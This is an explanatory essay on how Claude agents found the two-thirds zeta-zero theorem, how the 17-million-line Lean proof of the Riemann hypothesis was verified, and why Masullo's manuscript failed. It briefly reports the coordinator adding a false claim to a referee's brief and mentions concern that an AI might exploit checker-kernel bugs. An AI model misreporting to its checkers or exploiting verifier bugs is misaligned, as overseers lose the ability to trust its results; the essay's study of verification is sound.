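The coordinator told an agent called R4 to construct a mathematical object that would imply the Riemann hypothesis. It expected R4 to fail and asked for "the sharpest failure point". R4 soon found that the construction failed because it needed a quantity to behave like a count, which can't be negative. R4 calculated the quantity from the primes and found that it was negative on 21 to 38% of the critical line in the ranges it tested. A related matrix had dozens of negative eigenvalues, and in some cases more than a hundred.

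The coordinator reported the failure to Sumner and did nothing more with it for twelve hours. That evening, after almost every other attempt had also failed, Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions". One of the coordinator's seven suggestions reinterpreted R4's negative values using Lev Pontryagin's work on spaces in which some vectors have a negative squared length. In such a space, the number of independent negative directions limits how many pairs of non-real eigenvalues certain operators can have. If zeros off the critical line corresponded to such pairs, a limit on the negative directions would also limit the number of those zeros.

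A judge who saw only R4's report would probably have called it a competent negative result and taken it no further. The coordinator could use the result because it still had the report in its conversation and could connect it with a theorem that R4's brief had not mentioned.

It gave the new idea to an agent called E2. The idea depends on quadratic forms, which are sums of products of variables. Any quadratic form can be rewritten as squares with plus or minus signs. For example,

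$$2xy = \tfrac12(x+y)^2 - \tfrac12(x-y)^2,$$

which has one positive square and one negative square. There are many ways to rewrite a form like this, but they all give the same number of squares of each sign.

The Weil form is a much larger quadratic form that can be calculated from either the zeros of the zeta function or the primes. Each distinct zero on the critical line contributes a term like x². Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs at the same height, such as 0.7 + ti and 0.3 + ti, and each pair contributes a term like 2xy. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the form has no negative squares.

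E2's brief was to use the primes to limit the number of negative squares. About fifty minutes after its launch, E2 wrote that this could not work. Calculations can cover only a finite part of the form, and restricting a form can never increase its number of negative squares, only reduce it, so finding few of them doesn't show that there are few zeros off the line. E2 calculated parts of the form from the primes up to a million, at heights up to 2,400, and found no negative squares. No other result was possible, because earlier computations had already confirmed the Riemann hypothesis far beyond those heights.

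E2 also found that R4's matrix was not part of the Weil form. If it had been, a single genuine negative eigenvalue would have disproved the Riemann hypothesis. R4's numbers were right, but R4 and the coordinator had misunderstood what they meant. A strict checker could have caught the mistake twelve hours earlier, and the coordinator might then never have written E2's brief.

### How counting squares gives one half

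The fact that restricting a form can't create squares ruined the plan for negative squares, but E2 saw that it was useful for positive ones. Suppose there are N zeros in some range of heights, counting repeated zeros repeatedly. Let s be the number of distinct zeros on the line, p the number of distinct pairs off it, and n the number of positive squares in the calculated part of the form. An on-line zero and an off-line pair can each supply at most one positive square, but a pair uses up two zeros. Apart from small errors at the ends of the range,

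$$n \le s+p, \qquad N \ge s+2p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \ge 2n-N.$$

For example, if there are 12 zeros and 9 positive squares, at most three pairs of zeros can lie off the line, so at least six zeros are on it.

The lower limit on n comes from the primes. After scaling, the eigenvalues of the form's matrix add up to about N, and their squares add up to about 4N/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least N² ÷ (4N/3) = 3N/4 of the eigenvalues are positive. For example, with 12 zeros, the eigenvalues add up to 12 and their squares to 16. Nine eigenvalues of 4/3 meet both conditions, but eight positive eigenvalues are too few because their squares would add up to at least 18, the total when each is 1.5. So n is at least 3N/4, and s is at least 2(3N/4) − N = N/2.

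E2 checked the 3/4 by calculating from the primes alone. It got 0.766 at heights near 10,000, 0.762 near 50,000 and 0.757 near a million. It also tested the count on invented sets of zeros, including some with none on the line, and the guaranteed number of zeros on the line never exceeded the actual number.

Part of this argument appeared in E2's work before the rest. About an hour into the run, E2 wrote a program to look for negative squares and, without explaining why, added a column counting the eigenvalues that the primes guarantee to be positive. A judge checking the program against the brief would have found the column correct but irrelevant. Seventy-seven minutes later, after a long stretch in which it wrote almost nothing, E2 wrote out the whole argument for one half.

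E2 reported its result as "PARTIAL" because the route in its brief had failed, and it asked for referees. The main concern it listed was that the argument was "too short to be new", so either someone had already published it or it contained an error that E2 couldn't find.

### Two thirds, against the brief's advice

Several hours later, Sumner wrote "Push it to 2/3", a request the coordinator had predicted three minutes earlier. Two thirds was a natural target because Hugh Montgomery had proved in 1973 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple (not repeated).

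One agent looked for better test functions and got only from 50% to 50.66%. A second, called E2-pairs, received a brief that correctly identified what E2's argument had wasted. The Cauchy–Schwarz step allows for nine eigenvalues of 4/3. But a simple zero on the line, far from any others, gives an eigenvalue of 1, and an isolated pair very close to the line gives one of about 2. If all eigenvalues were of these two kinds, the example with 12 zeros would require

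$$s+2p=12, \qquad s+4p=16,$$

so there would be two pairs and eight zeros on the line, which is two thirds. Pairs further from the line would make the sum of squares larger, so there would be room for even fewer of them.

But zeros close to one another interact, and the eigenvalues can then take values in between. The coordinator concluded that this approach would fail and recommended using the sums of the cubes and fourth powers of the eigenvalues instead. The brief already contained the inequality (x − 1)² ≥ 0, which holds no matter how the zeros interact. But the coordinator had dismissed it because it gave a weaker result than Cauchy–Schwarz when used to count all the positive squares.

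E2-pairs read its files and then wrote nothing for 91 minutes, which Anthropic's timeline labels a "silent think". It then built small artificial examples in which zeros could interact freely, and searched for the smallest possible sum of squares. In all thirteen cases the minimum was s + 4p, the same as if the zeros did not interact. This contradicted the pessimistic view in the brief. E2-pairs tried to turn the pattern into a general inequality, but its next five candidates all had counterexamples.

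A little over three hours after its launch, it wrote down a lemma with a five-line proof. Let P be the part of the matrix that comes from zeros on the line, and Q the part from pairs off it. P has no negative eigenvalues and at most r positive ones, and Q has at most b positive eigenvalues. Then

$$r \ge 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,P + 4\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q - 4b - \|P+Q\|^2,$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues and the last term is the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues of P + Q. In the example with 12 zeros, the eight on-line zeros give tr P = 8 and the two pairs give tr Q = 4. The right-hand side is 16 + 16 − 8 − 16 = 8, so the lemma guarantees all eight.

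*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) bases its proof of this lemma on two simple inequalities, x² ≥ 2x − 1 and x² ≥ 4x − 4, which hold because (x − 1)² and (x − 2)² can't be negative. The proof applies the first to the on-line zeros and the second to the pairs. An inequality due to John von Neumann, which the brief had not mentioned, limits how much the two parts can cancel each other. The coordinator had already written down one of the key inequalities but had applied it to the wrong quantity.

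Four minutes after E2-pairs saved the lemma, a technical error stopped the agent mid-sentence. The coordinator looked through the agent's files, recognised what the lemma was for, checked the proof line by line and restarted the agent. E2-pairs then derived the two-thirds result in eleven minutes. It also explained why the recommended route would have failed. The primes determine the sum of the cubes, but that sum doesn't improve the bound. Fourth powers would help, but nobody knows how to calculate their sum from the primes in the range needed.

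### Referees with one part each

When E2's claim of one half arrived, the coordinator told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong". Within ten minutes, it had launched three referees with instructions to find the error. It forbade them to read one another's work and assigned each a different joint, meaning a part of the argument on which the rest depended:

- Referee A looked for ways in which distant zeros might distort the count.
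- Referee B checked the sums over primes for a hidden assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true.
- Referee C checked the algebra and the counting, and tried the argument on functions for which the hypothesis is false.

All three reported that their part survived. Referees A and B also noticed the same false premise elsewhere in the proof. E2 had assumed that its test functions hardly overlapped, so that the matrix of their overlaps was close to a multiple of the identity matrix. In fact, some combinations of test functions nearly cancel out, and dividing by this matrix could greatly amplify small errors. An agent that re-derived the sums over primes without seeing E2's proof also found the premise false.

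E2 had apparently run into a similar problem hours earlier. One of its first calculations, with different test functions, produced 33 negative eigenvalues where there should have been none. E2 changed the calculation to avoid dividing by the overlap matrix, but the written proof still relied on that division.

The repair was easy once someone had found the problem. Referee A proposed leaving out the division by the matrix, because counting positive squares doesn't require it. The coordinator gave a fourth referee two other possible repairs, but this referee chose A's and proved that it worked. Referee C noticed that E2's calculation also shows that at least three quarters of the zeros are distinct.

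These referees are better evidence for dividing up the work of checking than for checking with minimal context. Each had one assignment but could read the whole proof, and A and B found the false premise even though it was outside both their assignments. If each referee had received only its own part, they might all have missed the false premise.

The coordinator later sent the two-thirds lemma to two new referees. Referee Y saw only the statement at first and proved it in under two minutes. Referee X checked every inequality and found that the coordinator had added a false claim to X's brief that E2-pairs had never made. X put the probability that the lemma was correct at 0.99 or higher, but gave the whole two-thirds result only about 0.4. Y gave the result 0.93, assuming the sums over primes behind the one-half theorem were right.

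Most of X's doubt was about those sums, which it had not examined. Referee B and the agent that re-derived the sums had already checked them. E2 had also recalled, without internet access, a seemingly related paper by Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues, and the referees found it online and confirmed that it contained a published proof of the estimate E2 needed. So most of the evidence that could have reassured X already existed elsewhere in the project, but someone still had to put it together.

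Only the coordinator could do that, and it didn't treat agreement among its agents as proof. All the referees were instances of the same model and could have shared a misunderstanding. When the final draft was ready, the coordinator told Sumner that the next reader should be a person.

### People, Lean and a stronger theorem

Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, studied the argument and rederived it independently. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, experts on zeta zeros, also examined the paper. Claude and Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, produced a formal proof in Lean, which passed validation with the standard tool. The Lean proof removed the remaining doubt about individual inferences, including the sums that had worried referee X.

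None of the agents' checks showed that the lemma could prove more than the draft claimed. The draft stated that two thirds of the zeros are distinct and on the line, but that only half are simple and on the line. E2-pairs had concluded that its own argument could guarantee only a third for simple zeros. The published paper uses the same lemma to prove two thirds for simple zeros as well. It puts only the simple on-line zeros into P and moves the repeated ones into Q. A double zero on the line counts as two zeros and supplies one positive square, as an off-line pair does, so the same count works. Every step of the weaker argument was correct, so a referee looking for errors had no reason to suggest the change.

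The 67.2% comes from combining the lemma with the better test functions that had only raised E2's bound to 50.66%. Earlier work had already shown that at least 67.9% of the zeros are simple if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. He saw no way to extend the approach to the Riemann hypothesis itself. In September, Lamzouri's *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) replaced all the matrices with a single inequality and proved two further estimates. Lamzouri therefore understood the idea well enough to simplify and extend it within weeks, even though nobody had watched Claude find it.

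### What the coordinator could delegate

Trying many unrelated ideas was easy to delegate. Each attempt needed only a brief and a list of earlier failures to avoid, and thirty failed attempts did no harm to the rest. Checking, literature searches and numerical tests were also easy to delegate.

The coordinator chose good targets, but predicting which approach would work was much harder, and its advice on method was wrong both times. It told E2 to count negative squares, but the answer came from counting positive ones. It warned E2-pairs against the idea that worked and recommended one that didn't. An overseer who rewarded agents for following their instructions step by step would have marked both down at the decisive moment. The coordinator had also told E2 it would be valuable to find a new proof that some positive share of zeros lie on the line, so E2 could abandon the suggested method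 and still pursue the goal.

The agents also had enough time to change their minds. Within a single run, E2 proved how the zeros determine the squares, discovered that the planned method was empty and reversed it. Nobody tried dividing that run into ten-minute turns, so it is unclear whether a series of fresh agents could have done the same. They could have read E2's notes, but the notes don't explain the extra column or what happened during the silences.

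Sumner mostly sent encouragement and didn't judge the mathematics. But his request for more ideas led the coordinator back to R4's result, and his request for two thirds led to the lemma. Someone who can't evaluate a search may still be able to keep it going without knowing whether it is going in the right direction.

Some of the ideas had long been available. Enrico Bombieri showed in 2000 that negative squares in parts of the Weil form count pairs of zeros off the line. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, proved the bound again in November by combining Bombieri's method with one by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined the two 26 years before Claude.

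## The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, one machine-checked proof and one that failed

On 20 November 2026, two proposed proofs of the full Riemann hypothesis appeared within hours of each other. One was a library of 17 million lines of Lean that nobody had read from beginning to end, and it is correct. The other, a 940-page manuscript written without AI, does not prove the theorem, although an expert had been reading it for months.

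Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function lies on the critical line. Claude's August theorem had established this for at least two thirds of them. The zeros add waves to the count of primes, and zeros further to the right add waves that grow faster. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis therefore gives the best possible control over how far the count can differ from its expected value. For the primes below a million, it implies that the usual estimate, the logarithmic integral, is off by less than 550. The actual error is about 130.

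### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had rederived the August result, found the proof with Claude. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper because, he said, a written version took up more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

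The library has 175,187 modules, or files. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written. The library also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed by their remainders when divided by a given number. For example, about a quarter of all primes end in each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, and these functions give the error in that estimate.

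Nobody could referee such a proof in the usual way, but the mathematicians who rushed to check it had a list of things to look for, which Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard wrote the list with a different release in mind, the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had published in October. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, but that doesn't mean Lean had checked their main theorems. On Xena, Buzzard explains that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the main result. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

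Buzzard therefore asks four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code really prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

People can answer the last three by running programs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules without errors on the day of the announcement. Dozens of other people did the same and got an identical export, a file that contains the whole proof in raw form. The export is about 62 gigabytes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, an AI agent made by the company that produced the proof. This matters less because he also published the files, logs and commands, so others can repeat the checks instead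 of trusting the agent's report.

The third question still matters after the code compiles, because a library could contain a theorem called "riemannHypothesis" that is about something else, for example if its author had redefined the zeta function. To check for this, members of the Lean community wrote a separate file that contains only the intended statements and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly those statements.

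An author can also cheat by adding an axiom, such as one that states the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the kernel will accept the resulting one-line "proof". Lean can list every axiom a theorem relies on, and for all of Alpöge's main theorems the list contains only the three standard ones.

The fourth question had become more pressing during 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

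The usual precaution against a bug in a checker is to run several checkers by different authors, since they are unlikely to have the same bug. Lean's own kernel accepted every module, and nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted the export after 28 minutes. Carneiro's Lean4Lean stopped on five modules because they needed more steps than it allows by default, then accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

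This precaution doesn't help if Lean's logic itself has a flaw, because every checker that implements the logic correctly will accept the same false proof. Partly for this reason, Breitner had just built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, lemmas and so on) in a little over three minutes. A judge who was right about 99.9% of them would have wrongly rejected nearly 1,500.

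In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published on 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's questions in order and certified the proof on each. Checking a finished argument one inference at a time has probably never worked on a larger scale, and the programs did it without any understanding of what the argument was about.

### The lines that people had to read

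That leaves Buzzard's first question, the statement check. His example of a bad statement is the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero. Lean compiles it because a definition only has to make sense, not be true. It is false, so nobody could prove it. A finished proof therefore protects against statements that are accidentally false, but not against statements that are accidentally too weak.

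A program can compare two formal sentences, as the tools did for the third question, but it can't compare a formal sentence with an idea in mathematicians' heads. If someone wrote the idea down formally for a program to compare, people would have to check that new sentence against the idea instead.

For this proof the reading is short. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, identifies two files that contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 exist to support them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statement, plus five for the axioms, and works out what each condition is for. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is, in ordinary notation,

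$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

Without the second condition, the statement would be false, because zeta is zero at the negative even numbers. The third looks odd because zeta has no value at 1. Near 1 it behaves like 1/(s − 1), which grows without limit. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. As a side effect, Mathlib's zeta function has the value −0.977 at 1.

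David Loeffler and Michael Stoll wrote this part of Mathlib and describe the work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it did not exclude s = 1. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg warned that if the accidental value at s = 1 was 0, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value turned out not to be 0, so the condition excluding s = 1 changes nothing.

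Mathlib did not contain the statements about L-functions, so Alpöge's release supplied its own. One of them covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Someone reading quickly might not care whether the lower limit is "greater than 0" or "at least 0". But one of the simplest L-functions is

$$L(s) = (1-2^{-s})\,\zeta(s),$$

and its first factor is zero at s = 2πi/ln 2, or about 9.06i. This number has real part 0, so the statement is true with "greater than" and false with "at least". The reader has to know that these extra zeros exist.

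So even these few lines required expert knowledge. The Lean and Mathlib communities could rely on the statement about zeta because specialists in both Lean and number theory had examined it long before anyone had a proof. The lines also depend on Mathlib's definitions of every term they use, and the file of bare statements brings in 51,692 declarations.

Other theorems are much harder to state. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, and a recent formal statement of it takes more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the ones for the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups.

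Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. If one definition described the wrong group, the list would probably leave out a real one, and the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. This reasoning works for errors in the list, but not for a definition of "simple" that is too strict. Fewer groups would then have to be on the list, and the proof of this weaker theorem would succeed without exposing the error.

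### Where the difficulty is

The checks left mathematicians without an explanation for the result. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

They could at least find the hard part quickly. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components, with one difficult estimate and two fairly standard deductions from it. The estimate concerns sums over primes. The proof subtracts the expected value from these sums, leaving only the irregularity. A zero with real part 0.7 would add a wave of height roughly x^0.7 to such a sum.

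The estimate shows that certain combinations of these sums never exceed about x^0.5 on intervals from Y to Y^1.5, for arbitrarily large values of Y. (The exponent is slightly more than 0.5, but the excess can be made arbitrarily small.) At x = 10²⁰, x^0.5 is 10¹⁰ and x^0.7 is 10¹⁴, so the wave would exceed the bound. Therefore no zero can lie to the right of the critical line. Zeros come in pairs mirrored across the line, so none can lie to the left either.

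A mathematician can follow that outline without reading any Lean. The kernel has also checked the two deductions separately, with the estimate as an assumption. But the outline doesn't explain why the ceiling exists. That part of the proof uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. It also uses limits on the size of certain groups, in the style of the Iwasawa theory that Wiles tried to use in 1991.

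Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written the most detailed guide, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a 265-page draft that deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates that follow from published theorems. The draft then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language, none of which it proves outright. A reader can check how the argument fits together but must rely on the Lean code for proofs of those thirteen hypotheses, which contain the new mathematics.

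Relying on the code to support each piece of a written account is riskier than relying on it for the theorem, because it requires another statement check: someone has to confirm that each hypothesis in the account corresponds to something the code proves. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes result, on the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof, but anyone who explains his code in ordinary language faces it.

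### Six thousand small changes and one rewrite

Other people tried to shorten the code in a public project, which began by removing lemmas that the final theorems never use. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that automatic deletion could remove only about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including a good deal of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked.

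Then on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions.

| Version | Total lines |
|---|---|
| Alpöge's original, 20 November | 17,507,967 |
| The original after community trimming, 26 November | 13,737,791 |
| Readable edition of the rewrite, 25 November | 477,927 |
| Compact edition of the rewrite, 25 November | About 113,000 |

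Many reports give 300,000 and 76,000 lines for the two editions, because they leave out comments and blank lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The compact edition takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled. Rubinstein's team ran six checkers on the compact edition, and all accepted it.

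The public project adopted the readable edition and kept revising it. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counts more than 6,000 changes merged within a week, at up to 460 an hour. Before the project switched to the readable edition, such changes had cut the original by about a fifth. Another 2,000 changes to the readable edition left it at about 480,000 lines and reduced the number of declarations behind the final theorem by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks the effort is "stuck in a local minimum" and needs a bigger step to get out.

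Dividing up the work of checking the proof had succeeded completely, since a kernel can check the declarations one by one, but dividing up the work of improving it achieved much less. Each contributor could find a shorter proof of a lemma and use Lean to confirm that nothing had broken. But no single change of this kind can replace one route through the argument with another, because the lemmas that depend on the changed one must still work.

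This isn't a fair comparison, though. Sernau's team had Anthropic's computing power, and its members may have divided the rewrite into small pieces themselves once they had a new plan. Dehaye also acknowledges working on a competing way to shorten the proof. The public project had been running for only a week.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think mathematicians should not call Alpöge's code a proof, because, they argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. They accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, but think such a proof is special because a reader can in principle go through it alone and see why the theorem is true, without trusting anyone. Someone who believes a theorem because a program accepted 17 million lines has a good reason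 to believe it, but that reason is closer to testimony.

The blogger sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, replies that separating validity from understanding is the whole purpose of a formal system. Anyone who accepts that the system is sound and that the checker implements it correctly has to accept whatever the checker accepts, even without understanding the argument. The post was a response to a science communicator's joke that a 250,000-page proof is impossible to check. Sunshowers is clearly right that it can be checked, because a person with 50 gigabytes of memory to spare can check the export with con-leche in a few minutes.

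Much of this dispute is about the word "proof". The same post accepts that it is reasonable to say mathematicians don't yet have a full proof, and suggests calling the Lean code a "certificate". De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust is still valid under the new name, since running con-leche means trusting the program and the computer. But someone who reads a long proof alone has to trust their own attention over hundreds of pages, and that is usually less reliable than the program and the computer. A certificate is enough for an overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true.

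It isn't enough for mathematicians, who want to use the ideas elsewhere. Terence Tao of UCLA made that case in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer, before anyone knew of Alpöge's proof. McBurnett quotes his argument that proofs are going from scarce to abundant, while mathematics journals and prizes still reward whoever is first. Tao wants to shift credit to what he calls proof digestion, which covers exposition, refereeing, publication and "canonicalization". He considers canonicalization, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable part.

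By that standard, Poincaré's algebraic proof of Euler's formula is much closer to the right proof than Cauchy's rubber-surface proof is, and it came more than eighty years later.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well digested they were, and put the Riemann hypothesis last. Digestion has moved quickly since then. In addition to Rubinstein's draft, Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has written a 73-page account with Claude that lists the steps it assumes. Within ten days Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number fields, though its result assumes three published theorems. That is some evidence that people and AI systems can reuse a proof before anyone has fully explained it.

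AI systems may also do much of this work. Tao calls their record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because they tend to dwell on trivial points and rush through interesting ones. If that is right, a model's explanation could include every step and still leave out what a reader most needs.

### What Alpöge says about the search

Little is known about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. The main account is Alpöge's four-page note, whereas the August search left timestamped messages and notes. Torres, summarising a report in Quanta Magazine, describes months of repeated work in which Alpöge gave Claude expert guidance. By contrast, OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt each. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

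The note includes a timeline, and a reader has tried to match each step in it to the code. The map of the code grades these matches. The evidence is clear for some steps, but for others it is weak or consists only of fitting file names and positions. Even with the complete argument, outsiders can't reliably tell which part came from which stage of the search, let alone judge the decisions made along the way.

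Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that whenever something is really difficult, "our setup is just dumb at the moment". McBurnett calls the proof raw material for finding better definitions, which Lakatos would have called proof-generated concepts. If Alpöge is right, the proof is 17 million lines long partly because those concepts are missing. Checking each line could not have revealed a missing definition, since every line was correct.

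### Masullo's 940 pages

Alessandro Masullo's manuscript went through the opposite kind of review. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted it in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) a few hours after Alpöge's release. He wrote that Brian Conrad had been looking closely at it for months and had given extensive feedback, and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing anything.

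Torres reports that Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself describes the manuscript as far from ready.

A public project then set out to formalise it in Lean. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents took part. By the end of November they had found 293 statements that are false as printed, and had shown that the whole claim rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

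We can infer little from the first of these findings about whether the proof can be saved, although it sounds worse than the second because it comes to nearly one false statement every three pages. Suppose someone proves that n² + n is always even by writing that n² + n = n(n − 1), and that one of two consecutive numbers must be even. The equation is false, but changing the minus sign to a plus corrects it, and the rest of the proof is still valid.

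A formaliser takes every sentence literally, so the count of false statements can include misprints, missing conditions and conventions that a specialist would correct or fill in without noticing. Sun's strict grader rejected a valid proof for this kind of reason. Several false statements may come from one bad definition, and others may be in passages that the main argument never uses. By contrast, Wiles's 1993 manuscript had one serious gap, which took more than a year to repair.

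The step where Masullo's proof fails is a different kind of problem, because the statement is true but the manuscript doesn't prove it. The statement is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is true, so someone marking each statement in the manuscript true or false would now have to mark this one true. Proving it is as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Such a step doesn't have to look suspicious. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about adding up divisors. For a whole number n, let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The claim is that the divisors of n always add up to at most

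$$H + e^{H}\ln H.$$

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3. Anyone with a calculator could test many more cases, and all of them would pass. If this inequality appeared as a routine estimate on page 600 of a manuscript, a judge who checked it on examples would probably accept it.

To spot the problem, a reader has to ask instead what the rest of the proof needs from the step and how the author justifies it. That is easier to answer in Lean than on paper, because a formal proof has to mark every unproved claim and records everything that depends on it. The volunteers could work on separate parts of the 940 pages, and the result would still show which gap mattered. Conrad, an expert, read the manuscript with the whole argument in mind, and his months of feedback had not led anyone to give up on the proof.

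To save the proof, Masullo would have to either prove the missing step by another method or cite Alpöge's theorem. Citing the theorem would make the argument valid once he had corrected the argument's false statements, but the other 900 or so pages would then add nothing to the proof.

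## Which kinds of reasoning resist checking one step at a time

Volunteers using Lean found the gap in Masullo's manuscript by tracing what the rest of the proof depended on. Step-by-step checking did not always work this well. The table compares nine cases, counting Alpöge's and Masullo's proposed proofs as separate cases.

| Case | Finished argument checkable in steps? | Search checkable in steps? | What checking missed |
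|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with people | Partly; judges rejected most true claims | Partly; relay players solved 4 of 40 puzzles | Context outside a quotation, and flaws neither debater could find |
| Training on step labels | Mostly, for school and competition problems | Poorly; labels penalise useful mistakes | Missing cases, and false facts in a rigorous style |
| Euler's formula | Yes, once "polyhedron" had a fixed definition | Only small parts, such as counting edges | Solids that break the formula |
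| Poincaré's memoir | Yes, but nobody knew which page to check | Only after he had chosen which ideas to combine | Two false claims that supported the same conclusion |
| Wiles's proof | Yes, by experts in 1993 and by Lean in 2026 | No; the method that worked had looked like a dead end | An unfinished construction, until Katz read it line by line |
| Ramanujan's results | Yes, after others supplied proofs | No; he left almost no steps | False formulas that passed numerical tests |
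| Two-thirds theorem | Yes, by AI referees, people and Lean | Partly; agents could test ideas separately, but the coordinator could not predict which would work | A stronger theorem that the same lemma proves |
| Alpöge's proof | Yes, by Lean | Unknown; there is little record | No errors, but there is still no explanation |
| Masullo's manuscript | Yes, in Lean, and it failed | Unknown | A step as hard as the whole theorem, during months of expert reading |

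Some of these failures came from a lack of context. The judges of film reviews, for example, would have done better if they had read the reviews. Other difficulties remain even when the judge can see everything, such as choosing a definition, deciding which approach to drop, trusting a result that came without steps, comparing a formal statement with an idea, or deciding whether a theorem is worth having.

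### How mathematicians read proofs

Experts read each line of a proof in relation to the lines around it. For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates who were judging short proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, probably to work out the unstated reason why one line follows from another. A judge can do this only when shown a line together with its neighbours.

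The mathematicians Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos interviewed for *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs* (2011) also described looking for the main idea of a proof and asking whether such a method could work. Inglis and Alcock found little sign in readers' eye movements that they skimmed a proof before reading it closely, and the two pairs argued about this in print. Both may be right, since people don't always know how they read, and a proof of a few lines hardly needs an overview.

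In one study, 109 mathematicians judged a short proof in undergraduate calculus and disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when they read an objection that others had raised. So competent judges can disagree about a short, elementary argument that they can see in full, because they have different standards for what a proof may take for granted.

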